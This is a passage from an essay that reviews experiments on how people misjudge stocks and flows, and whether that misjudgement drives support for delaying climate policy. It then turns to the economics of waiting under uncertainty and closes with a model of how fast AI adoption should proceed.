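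To test whether effort mattered, the researchers told about half of the same 81 students that their answers would be inspected and used to compare the university with other highly ranked schools. This made no difference to how well they did.

Cronin and colleagues then tried a more practical incentive at George Mason University, telling 32 undergraduates that they could leave once they had answered everything correctly, or after an hour. Most people finish the task within ten minutes, so a correct first attempt would have saved them most of the hour. On the first attempt, 16 percent found the fullest minute, compared with 19 percent of 37 students without the incentive.

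The experimenter told the 32 students which answers were wrong, and they tried again. Many could hardly believe that they had made a mistake. By the second attempt, 28 percent had found the fullest minute. That rose to 56 percent by the third attempt and eventually to 81 percent, and the rest never found it. Students who had just been careless would have corrected themselves faster. Some of those who succeeded may have done so by elimination, because the graph has only a few distinctive points.

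### Counting to twenty-five

The most worrying result came from an exercise the researchers had meant as a hint. They told 37 George Mason undergraduates that a store started empty and that 10 people entered and 5 left each minute, then asked them to write down how many people were in the store in each of the first five minutes.

The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen of the 37 students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, giving the net flow for each minute instead of adding it up. A few may have thought the question asked for the change each minute, but their later answers suggest that this probably doesn't explain many of the errors. In the next task, none of the 18 identified the minute when the stock was highest, compared with 53 percent of the students who had done the exercise correctly.

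The hint may have helped a little overall. In the task that followed, 27 percent found the fullest minute and 38 percent the emptiest, compared with 8 and 16 percent in a similar group that hadn't done the exercise. If the students had known the principle and only needed reminding, such a direct reminder should have helped much more.

### Drawing the stock

In all of these tasks, participants named single minutes. Cronin and colleagues also asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in a store under one of eight patterns of entering and leaving, to see whether people expect a stock to follow the same pattern as its flows over the whole period. Overall, 54 percent drew the right shape. Success ranged from 83 percent when both flows were constant to 19 percent when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve.

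Seventy-one percent of the wrong drawings had exactly the shape of the inflow or the net flow. These made up about a third of all the drawings, since most students were right.

Some of these mistakes are less serious than others. In one pattern, the outflow was constant and the inflow rose in a straight line, so the stock should have curved upward more and more steeply. More than half of the students got this wrong, and nearly all of those who did drew a straight rising line. They understood that the stock was growing and missed only that its growth was speeding up.

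In the pattern closest to falling emissions, the inflow declined but stayed above the outflow until the end, so the stock kept rising, only more and more slowly. About 44 percent of the students got this pattern wrong, but only a third of those drew a falling stock. So about 15 percent of everyone who saw the pattern made the mistake that would lead someone to think a cut in emissions reduces the stock of carbon. That share was much higher in the carbon experiments, where students had to work backwards from a stock to its flows.

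### The Helsinki experiments

The strongest criticism of the department store task came from Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen (2013). In *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, they argued that the task measured how easily people can be misled. In their view, people understand accumulation if they can tell from the two flows whether a stock is rising or falling. None of the four questions tests this directly.

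They listed several features of the task that could mislead people. Participants learn from the easy questions about peak flows to look for answers at the peaks. The points where the net flow is greatest stand out on the graph, so they come to mind first, an effect that psychologists call the availability heuristic. The "can't be determined" box suggests that the problem might have no answer. Anyone who gets stuck on the question about the emptiest minute, which requires comparing two areas, may lose confidence in the rest.

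Cronin and colleagues had compared the task to an insight problem, which is very hard until the solver sees it the right way and easy after that. Hämäläinen and colleagues thought it strange to use such a puzzle to test whether people understand accumulation.

They tested their objections with 552 people in classes at the Helsinki University of Technology. Some questionnaires asked directly when the number of people in the store increased and when it decreased. Others left out the question about when the fewest people were in the store, or asked participants to explain to the manager how to use the graph.

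| Version of the task | Found when the store was fullest | Found when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions (193 people) | 50% | 34% |
| No question about the emptiest minute (52) | 69% | not asked |
| Written explanation (47) | 70% | 50% |
| Written explanation and no question about the emptiest minute (51) | 55% | not asked |
| Two direct questions, on when the number rose and when it fell (113) | 58% | 48% |
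| One direct question on both (63) | 90% | 76% |
| One direct question and smoother curves (32) | 88% | 72% |

The Finnish participants did about as well as the MIT students on the original questions, but nine in ten found the fullest minute with the best version. Changing a few words produced this large improvement, which shows that many people who fail the original task can solve it.

The results are less consistent than the 90 percent figure suggests. All 63 people in the class that reached it received the same questionnaire, so we don't know how they would have done with the original. In a larger class, where people were randomly assigned a version, only 58 percent succeeded when the direct question was split in two. If an explanation and a shorter task each raised success by about 20 points, combining them should have produced a higher success rate than the observed 55 percent. With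 about 50 people in a group, chance alone can easily move a result by ten points.

Participants can learn from the direct question that the number of people rises and then falls, which is a large part of the solution to the original puzzle. They still have to know that the rise lasts as long as more people enter than leave, and between 75 and 89 percent of them knew this.

### Words instead of graphs

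Psychologists in Heidelberg found a similar effect when they changed how they presented the problem and how participants answered it. The doctoral thesis *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (Fischer, 2015) describes an experiment in which 170 people saw how a stock, the number of people in a store, changed and had to work out the flows. In the original graph task, which showed one flow as a line and the other as a dot, 16 percent answered correctly. Drawing both flows as lines and stating how many people were in the store at the start raised this to 40 percent. In a text version, adding only the starting number raised success from 40 to 80 percent.

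The starting number doesn't affect whether a stock rises or falls. It helps only people who are trying to add everything up, so probably many participants had been calculating and got stuck. This would also account for some of the MIT students who thought nobody could determine the answer.

In another study, 107 students and members of the public, with an average age of 48, answered plainly worded questions. One described a leaky bathtub whose tap has been running for ten minutes and whose water has just reached the right level. To keep it there, should one open the tap further, leave it alone or close it a little? The right answer is to close it a little, since the level has been rising. Someone who matches patterns would leave the tap alone, expecting a steady flow to keep the level steady.

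About 85 percent of answers to questions of this kind were correct. Someone guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so the share of people who understood was probably closer to three quarters. Even so, these ordinary adults did far better than the MIT students had done with the graph.

Fischer and two colleagues also had the same people answer a question first in words and then by drawing lines. Success was about 40 percent lower with drawings. After correctly writing that inflow and outflow must be equal, 22 percent of participants drew two clearly separate parallel lines. They apparently thought parallel lines showed equality.

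This weakens the evidence from the carbon study in which students drew both flows, because some who left a gap between emissions and removal may have meant to draw them as equal. Difficulty with graphs can't account for all of the error, since the executives who worked without graphs made it too.

Fischer found that people copied the stock's shape about as often when the graph showed the inflow moving differently from the stock as when it didn't. Pattern matching is therefore more than a product of misleading graphs, even if the drawing tasks exaggerated how many people use it.

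### Seeing the whole graph

People also differ in whether they tend to notice the whole or its parts. Fischer and Gonzalez showed 148 people figures in which many small shapes form a large one, such as a triangle made of squares. Those who tended to notice the large shape did better on the department store task and used the correlation heuristic less.

The researchers could also shift people's attention. Participants who had practised looking at whole maps did better afterwards than those who had looked for details on the same maps, probably because the answer depends on how two lines relate over half an hour, which someone studying the peaks will miss. Thinking more carefully doesn't seem to help in the same way. Fischer cited five experiments by the psychologist Ben Newell in which encouraging people to deliberate did not improve their understanding.

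The figures and the maps may not involve the same mental process. The large triangle exists only because of how the squares are arranged, while the outline of a country doesn't depend on where its capital is. Fischer acknowledged this difference and left it for later research.

In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) made 18 versions of the department store graph, varying where the lines crossed, which of the two areas was larger, and by how much. They asked 957 people online to judge which area was larger in each version and to solve the department store task with one of them.

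About 98 percent of the area judgments were correct, but only 18 percent of participants identified the minute when the stock was highest, and only 13 percent identified the minute when it was lowest. No version of the graph made a significant difference, and people who judged the areas better did no better on the stock questions.

This is good evidence against the suggestion that people fail because they can't compare the areas. It also fits the Helsinki finding that smoother curves brought no improvement. It casts doubt on the idea that people only need to see the whole graph, because these participants had just compared whole areas 18 times and most still failed. They had less education than the MIT students, which may partly explain why they did so much worse.

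The objection about question wording still stands, because Gonzalez and colleagues kept the original questions. They noted that Fischer and Gonzalez had found fewer errors with questions about the overall trend, and recommended further experiments on this.

### How much is a reasoning error

In the Helsinki results, half of the participants given the original questions failed to find the minute when the most people were present. On a question that asked only when the number of people rose and fell, between 11 and 25 percent failed, depending on the class and the wording. Those people either didn't know the principle or couldn't apply it to a graph. This comparison suggests that reasoning errors cause roughly a fifth to a half of the failures, and the format of the questions causes the rest.

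Two other results are in the same range. About 15 percent of the answers to the plain-language Heidelberg questions were wrong, and about 15 percent of the MIT students drew a falling stock when the inflow fell but still exceeded the outflow. But the estimate is rough, because nearly half of the George Mason students couldn't add up a flow of five people a minute. The share of real reasoning errors probably varies a lot with education and training.

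People who understand accumulation when a question prompts them to consider it may still misjudge it without the prompt. News reports about emissions rarely include such prompts, so the original task, despite its faults, may be closer to everyday life than the versions most people can solve.

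## Whether the error leads people to support delay, and what corrects it

Someone can get the arithmetic of accumulation wrong in a classroom and still want governments to cut emissions immediately. The case against waiting therefore needs evidence about both what people misjudge and what they want done.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suspected that many people favour waiting because they misjudge how carbon accumulates. On their account, these people assume that the amount of carbon in the air rises and falls with emissions, so both the carbon and the harm it causes would decline soon after emissions did. Cutting emissions in twenty years would then work almost as well as cutting them today, and waiting would seem prudent because people would know more by then.

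The 2007 study offered this only as a hypothesis and didn't ask its students which policies they preferred.

The same mistake could also make people more willing to act. A student who thinks that emissions only have to level off will expect the remedy to be cheap, and may see no reason to delay. If she learns that emissions must fall by half or more, she may decide that this costs too much or that the cause is hopeless. Only studies that measure both understanding and policy preference in the same people can show which effect is stronger, and researchers have run very few.

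### What the polls measure

The 2007 study cited a poll that Kull published in 2001 to show that many people favour delay. Nearly 60 percent of respondents wanted either to deal with the problem gradually or to put off costly steps until the danger was certain.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked a very similar question in 2011. *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub* (Guy, Kashima and colleagues, 2013) gives the wording and results. Of the Australians polled, 41 percent wanted to begin taking steps now "even if this involves significant costs". Another 40 percent saw the problem as gradual and preferred to deal with it gradually, "by taking steps that are low in cost", and 19 percent wanted no costly steps until they were sure. The last two groups, 59 percent in total, favoured some kind of delay, almost the same share as in Kull's poll.

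The full wording makes these results harder to interpret because the question mixes the timing of action with its cost. Someone who would insulate every house in the country tomorrow but opposes a heavy carbon tax belongs in the 40 percent, although she doesn't favor delay. The 19 percent probably include people who doubt that warming is a problem at all, and that doubt need not come from misunderstanding how stocks accumulate.

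Believing that the effects will be gradual isn't a stock-flow failure either, because warming is gradual by the standards of everyday life. The mistake would be to conclude that a gradual problem allows a gradual response, and the polls didn't record how people reasoned from the pace of the problem to the pace of the response.

### Direct tests

Guy and colleagues came closest to testing the whole claim. In May 2011 they gave an online survey to 100 students at an Australian university and randomly chose some of them to first read a story in which an accident at a chemical plant forces residents to run water through their bathtubs to flush the pipes. Those students then read a matching explanation of how carbon accumulates in the air, and paired each element of the bathtub with its counterpart.

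All 100 students learned, from either a sentence or a graph, that people emit about 7.8 GtC a year and that natural processes remove about 3.1. They marked on a scale from 0 to 10 the emissions rate that would stabilise carbon dioxide by 2030. The right answer was 3.1. They also chose one of the three Lowy statements.

Eighty-one percent of the students who had read the bathtub story wanted to act now, compared with 52 percent of the others. The effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Because the researchers assigned the story at random, ideological differences between the groups are also unlikely to explain it.

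If the story had worked by improving the students' grasp of accumulation, those who wanted to act now should have given lower estimates than those who preferred to go gradually. But the first group's estimates averaged 5.17 GtC and the second group's averaged 5.10 GtC, both about 2 GtC too high.

The results for the separate groups point the same way.

| Group | Average estimate (correct answer 3.1) | Wanted to act now |
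|---|---|---|
| No story, figures in a sentence | 5.34 | 69% |
| No story, figures in a graph | 5.18 | 35% |
| Story, figures in a sentence | 3.92 | 81% for both story groups together |
| Story, figures in a graph | 6.13 | 81% for both story groups together |

The accuracy of a group's estimates seems to have been unrelated to its support for immediate action. The two groups without the story were about equally wrong, yet people in one were almost twice as likely to want immediate action. The two groups with the story differed by more than 2 GtC in their estimates, but not significantly in how many wanted to act.

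This evidence against the causal claim is limited because each group had only about 25 students, so a real difference of up to roughly 1 GtC between the supporters of action and the gradualists, in either direction, would still fit the results. The comparison also didn't control for ideology, trust, willingness to pay or how much the students cared about the distant future. Random assignment doesn't rule out the influence of these factors, because the students chose their own policy positions.

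A single number is also a crude measure of understanding. A student might have grasped that the tub was filling dangerously fast without knowing where to mark the scale. In that case, the story did work by giving students a rough understanding. But it may also have worked because a chemical accident is alarming, or because the students guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Guy and colleagues mention earlier findings that stories make a message more persuasive.

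They repeated the experiment with 335 members of the Australian public, whose average age was 44. The story improved accuracy in this sample too, but in the abstract they report a shift in policy preference only for the students.

Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, tried to measure the link between the error and support for delay among people taking a free online course on sustainability. Their policy question was better than the one in the polls because one option described a wait-and-see policy exactly: society should reduce emissions later, in response to climate impacts as they occur. But 93 percent of the 167 people who answered wanted strong action today, so very few can have chosen that option.

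Only 21 percent of the 214 people in the study solved the main carbon task, which asked them to choose the paths of emissions and removal that would stabilise the concentration. Even if all of them wanted strong action, about seven in ten of the people who wanted strong action must have failed the task. People therefore don't need to understand accumulation to support climate policy.

But Sterner and colleagues acknowledged that a sample in which nearly everyone agrees can't show whether understanding sways undecided people. They also wrote that earlier research on stock-flow failure in the climate context had not explicitly tested the link with policy support, but Guy and colleagues had tested it in a small comparison.

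Other researchers have sometimes treated the link as established. *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity* (Dutt and Gonzalez, 2011) says in its abstract that misjudging the growth of carbon dioxide "results in wait-and-see behavior", but its introduction says only that it "likely encourages" such behaviour. The paper takes the link as a premise and tests whether pictures help people draw accumulations.

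### Other reasons to prefer delay

People who understand how stocks accumulate may still want to wait, and several of their reasons are better supported by evidence than stock-flow failure is. Guy and colleagues cite research by Dan Kahan showing that people's cultural worldviews predict their concern about climate change more reliably than their scientific literacy does. General scientific literacy isn't the same as understanding accumulation, so the error may still have an effect, but the finding suggests that teaching science will change opinion less than teachers might hope.

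Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013), in *Managing our debt*, give three reasons why the public is divided on climate change even though scientists largely agree: worldviews, deliberate attempts to manufacture doubt, and poor understanding of how warming works. Stock-flow failure is only part of that poor understanding.

Some people care less about harm the further in the future it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, damage worth 1,000 euros in 50 years counts as about 228 euros today. Someone who discounts at this rate could accept every figure about carbon in the air and still refuse to pay 300 euros now to prevent the damage.

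Cost, distrust and practical obstacles can also lead people to support delay, and some of these are good reasons to wait. A coal miner has more to lose from a fast transition than an office worker. A voter has a reason to vote against a carbon tax if she expects other countries to keep emitting or her own government to waste the revenue. Guy and colleagues point to practical obstacles such as a lack of alternatives to driving and buildings that waste energy.

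People may also believe that harm is quickly reversible without relying on pattern matching. Sterner and colleagues cite work by Dryden and others (2018), who asked people how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Typical answers implied that it would be gone within decades, but some of it remains for thousands of years. Someone who overestimates how fast carbon dioxide leaves the air can apply mass balance correctly and still conclude that a late cut in emissions would work.

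Finally, the preference for delay may come before the error. A person who dislikes regulation for other reasons has a motive to believe that atmospheric carbon will fall quickly whenever people decide to cut emissions. So a survey finding that people who misjudge accumulation are more likely to favour delay wouldn't show that the error caused the preference. Training that corrected the error in a randomly chosen half of the participants, and changed nothing else, would be a much better test. Studies of how to correct the error can therefore also provide evidence about whether it matters for policy.

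### Analogies

In the student experiment by Guy and colleagues, the bathtub story improved estimates for students who received the figures in a sentence, but made no significant difference for those who received a graph. Among students who read the story, 17 percent gave exactly the right answer, 3.1, when the figures came in a sentence, and none did when they came in a graph. Requiring the exact answer is strict, but the averages show the same contrast.

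Sterner and colleagues tested how far such help carries over to another problem. After the main carbon task, they randomly assigned people to answer a direct question about carbon, answer a direct question about a bathtub, or read an explanation of the bathtub analogy. Then everyone did the carbon task again.

| What people did in between | Solved the carbon task before | Answered the direct question | Solved the carbon task after |
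|---|---|---|---|
| Question about carbon (74 people) | 26% | 54% | 24% |
| Question about a bathtub (77) | 17% | 70% | 29% |
| Read the bathtub analogy (63) | 22% | none asked | 30% |

Only the gain after the bathtub question came close to statistical significance (p = 0.08). No group repeated the task without some help in between, so part of this gain may come from seeing the same task twice. Most people who knew how to stabilise the water in a tub couldn't apply that knowledge to the next problem. The group that answered a question about carbon did no better afterwards, although more than half had just correctly stated or guessed that emissions must fall to equal removal.

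The participants' written reasons help explain why one analogy doesn't work for everybody. About 26 percent matched the shapes of curves, and 23 percent reasoned correctly from mass balance. Another 17 percent were distracted by facts about the world, such as population growth and deforestation, and predicted what would happen instead of working out what the scenario required. Another 7.5 percent thought emissions had to fall below removal to make up for past emissions. That mistake makes the necessary cut look larger than it is, so it is unlikely to encourage complacency.

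An analogy can even do harm. Guy and colleagues describe an experiment by Moxnes and Saysel (2009), who asked people to set emissions decade by decade so that carbon dioxide would stabilise at a given level. Some first read about keeping the right amount of air in a mattress for children to play on, with no mention of carbon dioxide. Others imagined the atmosphere as a balloon with one opening for air to enter and another for it to leave. People set emissions too high in every version. The mattress reduced the error most, and the balloon group made the largest errors. The balloon seems at least as close to the real atmosphere as the mattress, so researchers apparently can't tell whether an analogy will help just by looking at it.

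Newell and colleagues tested whether comparing carbon to personal debt corrects the error. Students at the University of New South Wales saw a debt rise from just over $600 and level off at $950 in week 21. They had to plot the weekly spending that would produce this pattern, given earnings of $40 a week. Thirteen of 25 students correctly lowered spending to equal earnings. In a second group, which did the same task with carbon, only 2 of 25 lowered emissions to equal removal. A third group of 25 did the carbon task with instructions to think of it as debt, and 7 got it right.

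The debt problem was clearly easier than the carbon problem, but the evidence that the debt analogy helps people with the carbon problem is weak. A difference of seven against two could easily be chance in groups of this size. The researchers' analysis of how far the estimates were off lowered the probability that the analogy made no difference only from 50 percent to 24 percent. They also ran the three groups one after another over four months, without random assignment.

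Debt may also help students draw the right curve without thinking about accumulation. Most people have heard that anyone in debt should spend less, so a student can draw a falling line just by following that advice. The same instinct doesn't lead to the right curve for savings, and a later experiment with savings suggested that the success with debt had been a coincidence.

*A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning* (Kary, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) pooled six studies with 202 students, including the 75 from the debt experiment, and used a statistical model to sort the students by the line they drew. Fewer students drew a rising line when the task was about debt or included the debt analogy than when it was only about carbon. This strengthens the evidence that debt tasks and analogies make people less likely to copy the curve. But the model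 counted any falling line as a better answer, and a line can fall without ever reaching the rate of removal.

Pictures also help, at least while people are looking at them. Dutt and Gonzalez gave 132 adults in Pittsburgh a stock of 10 units with a constant outflow of 2 and an inflow that rose from 2 to 10 over five periods. The stock should go 10, 12, 16, 22, 30, rising faster each period. Some people saw the flows as lines on a graph, and others saw drawings of containers with small circles going in and out. Those who saw the containers underestimated the growth less, whether the units were marbles or carbon dioxide. A second experiment found the same advantage over both graphs and text.

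Each of these results comes from a single sitting, so they don't show whether the improvement lasts. Of the analogies, only the bathtub story has good evidence of an effect on policy preference.

### Practice and courses

A simulator gives people something closer to experience. *Human control of climate change* (Dutt and Gonzalez, 2011) describes one in which players try to bring carbon dioxide to a goal and keep it there by changing emissions and watching what happens. The researchers explain the simulator with the bathtub analogy and can vary how long players wait for feedback.

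Playing a simulator game is probably good practice, but reaching the goal doesn't prove that a player understands accumulation. Unless the delay is long, someone can succeed without that understanding by cutting emissions whenever the concentration gets too high. A good test would be a new problem on paper after the game. People also seem to learn more from simulators when an instructor guides the session than when they use them alone.

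Group discussion may help in a similar way, since a member who understands mass balance can talk the others out of copying the curve.

The best evidence of a substantial gain in accuracy comes from a course. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* (2010), Sterman studied MIT students who took his introduction to system dynamics, a field that models how stocks, flows and feedback change over time. They had eight class sessions, two of them entirely on stocks and flows, and did one assignment on the subject. In the ninth session, 167 of them each received one of eight patterns of people entering and leaving a store and drew a graph of the number inside. The previous year's class had done the same task, with the same eight patterns, on its first day.

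Twenty-five percent of the trained students drew the wrong shape, compared with 46 percent of the untrained class. The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow fell from 32.6 to 12.7 percent. The training helped most on patterns where the inflow changed in a straight line, including the one that most resembles falling emissions. Errors on these patterns fell from 46 to 15 percent. On patterns with a curved inflow, 41 percent of trained students still drew the wrong shape, down from 64 percent.

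The two classes were similar in age, education and work experience, and had the same teacher and room. But Sterman didn't assign students to them at random. The trained students had also done the original department store task on their first day, while the untrained students were seeing a problem of this kind for the first time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with that task.

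Sterman gave no later test, so nobody knows how much the students remembered a year later. It is also uncertain, as Sterman himself noted, whether they would apply the principles outside the classroom, where nothing would remind them to. The final task differed from the one on the first day, but it was still about a shop, and the students did it in a course that had just taught them about stocks and flows.

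Earlier studies give reason to doubt that training corrects the error. Sterman reviews three experiments by Pala and Vennix (2005). Students on a system dynamics course improved more on the department store task than students on a research methods course, but another class did worse on a manufacturing problem after a semester of training. Training did not significantly improve performance on the climate task.

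He also reviews a 90-minute crash course by Kainz and Ossimitz, after which success on a simple bathtub problem rose from 36 to 54 percent. Only 64 of the 94 people who took the course did the second test. If the weaker students skipped it, the success rate would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

### Playing at climate negotiations

World Climate is a role-playing exercise designed to do more than improve accuracy. Participants play delegates at United Nations climate talks and pledge cuts in emissions. A simulator then shows how their pledges would affect the climate. The first pledges usually fall far short, so the participants have to negotiate again.

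In a study published in 2018, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after such sessions. On average, people knew more about climate change afterwards, felt more urgency and were more willing to act. The increase in willingness to act was associated with the increase in urgency, but not with the gain in knowledge. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets changed about as much as the others.

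These results fit the student experiment with the bathtub story, in which preferences also changed without any sign that greater accuracy was the cause. They are weaker evidence in one respect, because the researchers had no comparison group that did something else for the same few hours. Intending to act is different from supporting a particular policy, and surveys right after an exciting game can't show whether the change lasts.

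Players of En-ROADS, a related simulator, choose policies such as a carbon price or subsidies for clean energy and see how far each one lowers future temperatures. This teaches them about costs, delays, and which policies work. If their preferences change, it will be hard to say which lesson caused the change. That may not matter for teaching, but it makes the change weak evidence that stock-flow failure causes support for delay.

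### Where the causal claim stands

Many people believe that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises and falls with emissions, even if the format of the questions exaggerates how many. Training can reduce the same mistake in simpler problems. Some evidence also suggests that people think carbon dioxide disappears quickly, which would make a late cut in emissions look effective. The evidence that these mistakes lead people to support delay is weak. The most direct test found no sign of it, and many people who want strong action make the same mistakes.

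That test was too small to show that the step is false. A better one would recruit people who are undecided about climate policy and record their ideology, their trust in government and how much they are willing to pay. It would then randomly assign them to a lesson on accumulation, an equally alarming lesson on climate damage that omits accumulation, or no lesson. Several months later, participants would say how fast they think harm could be reversed and which policies they support, then try a new accumulation problem. If the lesson on accumulation changed policy preferences more than the lesson on damage did, and mainly among people who could now solve the problem, that would be good evidence for the causal claim.

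If half of the people given the alarming lesson wanted to act now, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a further gain of ten percentage points. Guy and colleagues had about 50 students with the story and 50 without.

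## When waiting for evidence is the better choice

Someone who answers every bathtub question correctly can still decide to wait. Acting early costs money, the harm may never come, and in a few years people may know whether it will. If they can still fix the problem then, waiting avoids spending money to prevent a harm that was never going to happen.

### Keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, while studying land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a wild area that people could develop now or later. A society that waits a year can still build on the area, but it can't get the wilderness back once it has built. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth to them, leaving it alone has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. This option value exists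 even for a society that doesn't mind risk.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts with averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Suppose a road is worth 6 if a city builds it now and 5 if it builds next year. The forest in the way is worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances, and a survey will show which by next year. The forest is worth 5 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds at once and gains 6. A planner who waits for the survey keeps the forest half the time, gaining 10, and builds the road the other half, gaining 5, for an average of 7.5.

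The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the survey. Without it, the planner who waits will build the same road a year late and gain 5 instead of 6. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* argues that, for public decisions in general, delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance.

### Sunk money and lasting stocks

Waiting protects the forest, but a government that waits to act on pollution lets it continue. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that economists have two versions of option value. Environmental economists developed one to value preserving an ecosystem, and investment theorists developed the other to value postponing an investment. An emissions policy involves both.

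*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes how irreversibility can favor either waiting or acting early. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But pollution that stays in the air for decades is also hard to reverse, which is a reason to act early.

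Neither consideration always outweighs the other. Pindyck reports a model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution never leaves the environment. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, then the faster people expect to learn, the less they should emit at first. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can justify either higher or lower early emissions. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the case for early caution doesn't hold in general for global warming either. A stock that nobody can drain restricts later choices only if people later want to drain it, and they may find that deep cuts in emissions are enough.

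*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution. It concludes that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

Pindyck gives an example that shows how strong the case for waiting can be. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and ending those emissions permanently costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. About 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. Each accumulated ton currently does $20 of damage a year, and the damage per ton changes unpredictably, typically by about 20 percent a year. The discount rate is 4 percent.

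Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the government should end the emissions once the damage reaches $16 a ton. At $20, ending them immediately would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the option to end them later is worth $0.78 billion, because the damage might fall and make the expense unnecessary. In this model the government should wait until the damage reaches $32, or about $60 if the damage were twice as unpredictable.

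The threshold also depends on how long the stock lasts. If the pollutant never disappeared, the threshold under the same formula would be about $21, just above the current damage.

These results depend on assumptions that favour waiting. Pindyck treats the entire cost as sunk, which he acknowledges may be extreme. In his model, the damage also changes smoothly, so the government can watch it approach $32 and then end all emissions at once. A government would have to start sooner if it needed twenty years to replace its power stations or expected the damage to jump.

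### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows where accumulation matters. Suppose that action costs 10, now or later, and that the harm has a 30 percent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody ever acts, it does 60 of damage. People who wait will learn whether the harm is real and act only if it is.

Acting now costs 10 in every case. If late action can still prevent all the harm, waiting costs

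0.3 × 10 = 3

on average, because 70 percent of the time nobody has to pay anything. The freedom to wait is therefore worth 7.

Now suppose that waiting leaves 40 of harm that late action can't prevent. Waiting then costs

0.3 × (10 + 40) = 15

on average, and acting now is better. With C for the cost of action, p for the probability of harm and R for the residual harm, which is what late action can't prevent, waiting is the better choice when

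p × (C + R) < C, or R < C × (1 − p) / p

In this example the break-even residual harm is about 23. It depends heavily on how likely the harm is.

| Probability that the harm is real | Residual harm above which acting now is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 30% | 23 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 2.5 |

Stock-flow failure distorts estimates of R. Someone who expects the harm to recede as soon as people cut the flow puts R near zero, so she estimates the cost of waiting at 3 when it is 15. She may then make the wrong choice even if she is right about the cost of action and the probability of harm.

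R also grows during the wait if the harm comes from an accumulating stock. If each year of delay adds 2 units of lasting harm, waiting is better if the evidence arrives within 11 years, and acting at the start is better if it takes 12 years or more.

The evidence may also fail to arrive in time. Suppose late action could prevent all the harm, but there is only a 50 percent chance that people notice it before it does its full 60 of damage. The average loss from waiting is then 10.5, slightly more than from acting now, even though the harm is completely reversible until the damage is done.

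People can also do something in between. If a precaution that costs 2 today reduces the residual harm from 40 to 10, then taking the precaution and waiting costs

2 + 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 8

This is better than acting fully now and much better than waiting without the precaution.

### The dispute over when to cut emissions

Climate researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* that the world could stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide more cheaply by letting emissions grow for some time and then cutting them more steeply. They took into account that carbon dioxide accumulates. They used carbon-cycle models to find emission paths that would stabilise the concentration, and compared early and late cuts that led to the same level.

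They preferred late cuts for several reasons. Power stations last for decades, so replacing them early wastes money. Clean technology would probably get cheaper, and money not yet spent on cuts could earn a return elsewhere. Carbon emitted early also has more time to leave the air, so the world could emit more in total and still meet the same limit on concentration. They still saw a need for early action, because steep cuts later would require research and different investments well beforehand.

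Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in the same journal in 1997. Their model included the slow pace at which energy systems change and the uncertainty about how strict the limit on carbon dioxide will have to be. Both make delay more expensive. Starting earlier reduces the risk that a strict limit will force a society to cut emissions very quickly, at great expense.

Long-lived equipment is a reason both to wait and to act early. Suppose power stations last 40 years and their owners replace 2.5 percent of them each year. Scrapping a station halfway through its life wastes money, as Wigley and his colleagues pointed out. But if the owners keep building coal stations for another ten years, a quarter of all stations will be coal stations no more than ten years old. If the government then learns that it needs a strict limit, it will have to close many nearly new stations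 or accept their emissions for decades. So the cheapest policy may be to leave the old stations running and stop building new coal stations.

One reason for delay has since weakened. In the analysis by Wigley and his colleagues, emitting early allowed more total emissions because the limit was on concentration. But warming depends mostly on total emissions, so a temperature limit allows about the same total whether people emit early or late.

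The other reasons for waiting still have to be quantified. Whether waiting for cheaper technology saves money depends on how fast prices fall and how much of that fall comes from people building and using the technology.

### Adopting AI while its harms are uncertain

Economists have since applied the same reasoning to AI, but "delay" can mean something different there. People who favour delay in the climate debate want to go on emitting, while those who favour it in the AI debate usually want to postpone adoption. A wait-and-see policy on AI lets adoption continue until harm appears.

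*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

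People learn about the danger just by waiting, no matter how many sectors use the technology. In the main example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has dropped to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In an example where half the sectors can't switch back and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies only about 3 percent of sectors should use the technology after 20 years, and 29 percent after 30. A technology that improves faster should spread even more slowly, over almost 60 years, because its greater power makes a disaster worse and its future benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces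 them.

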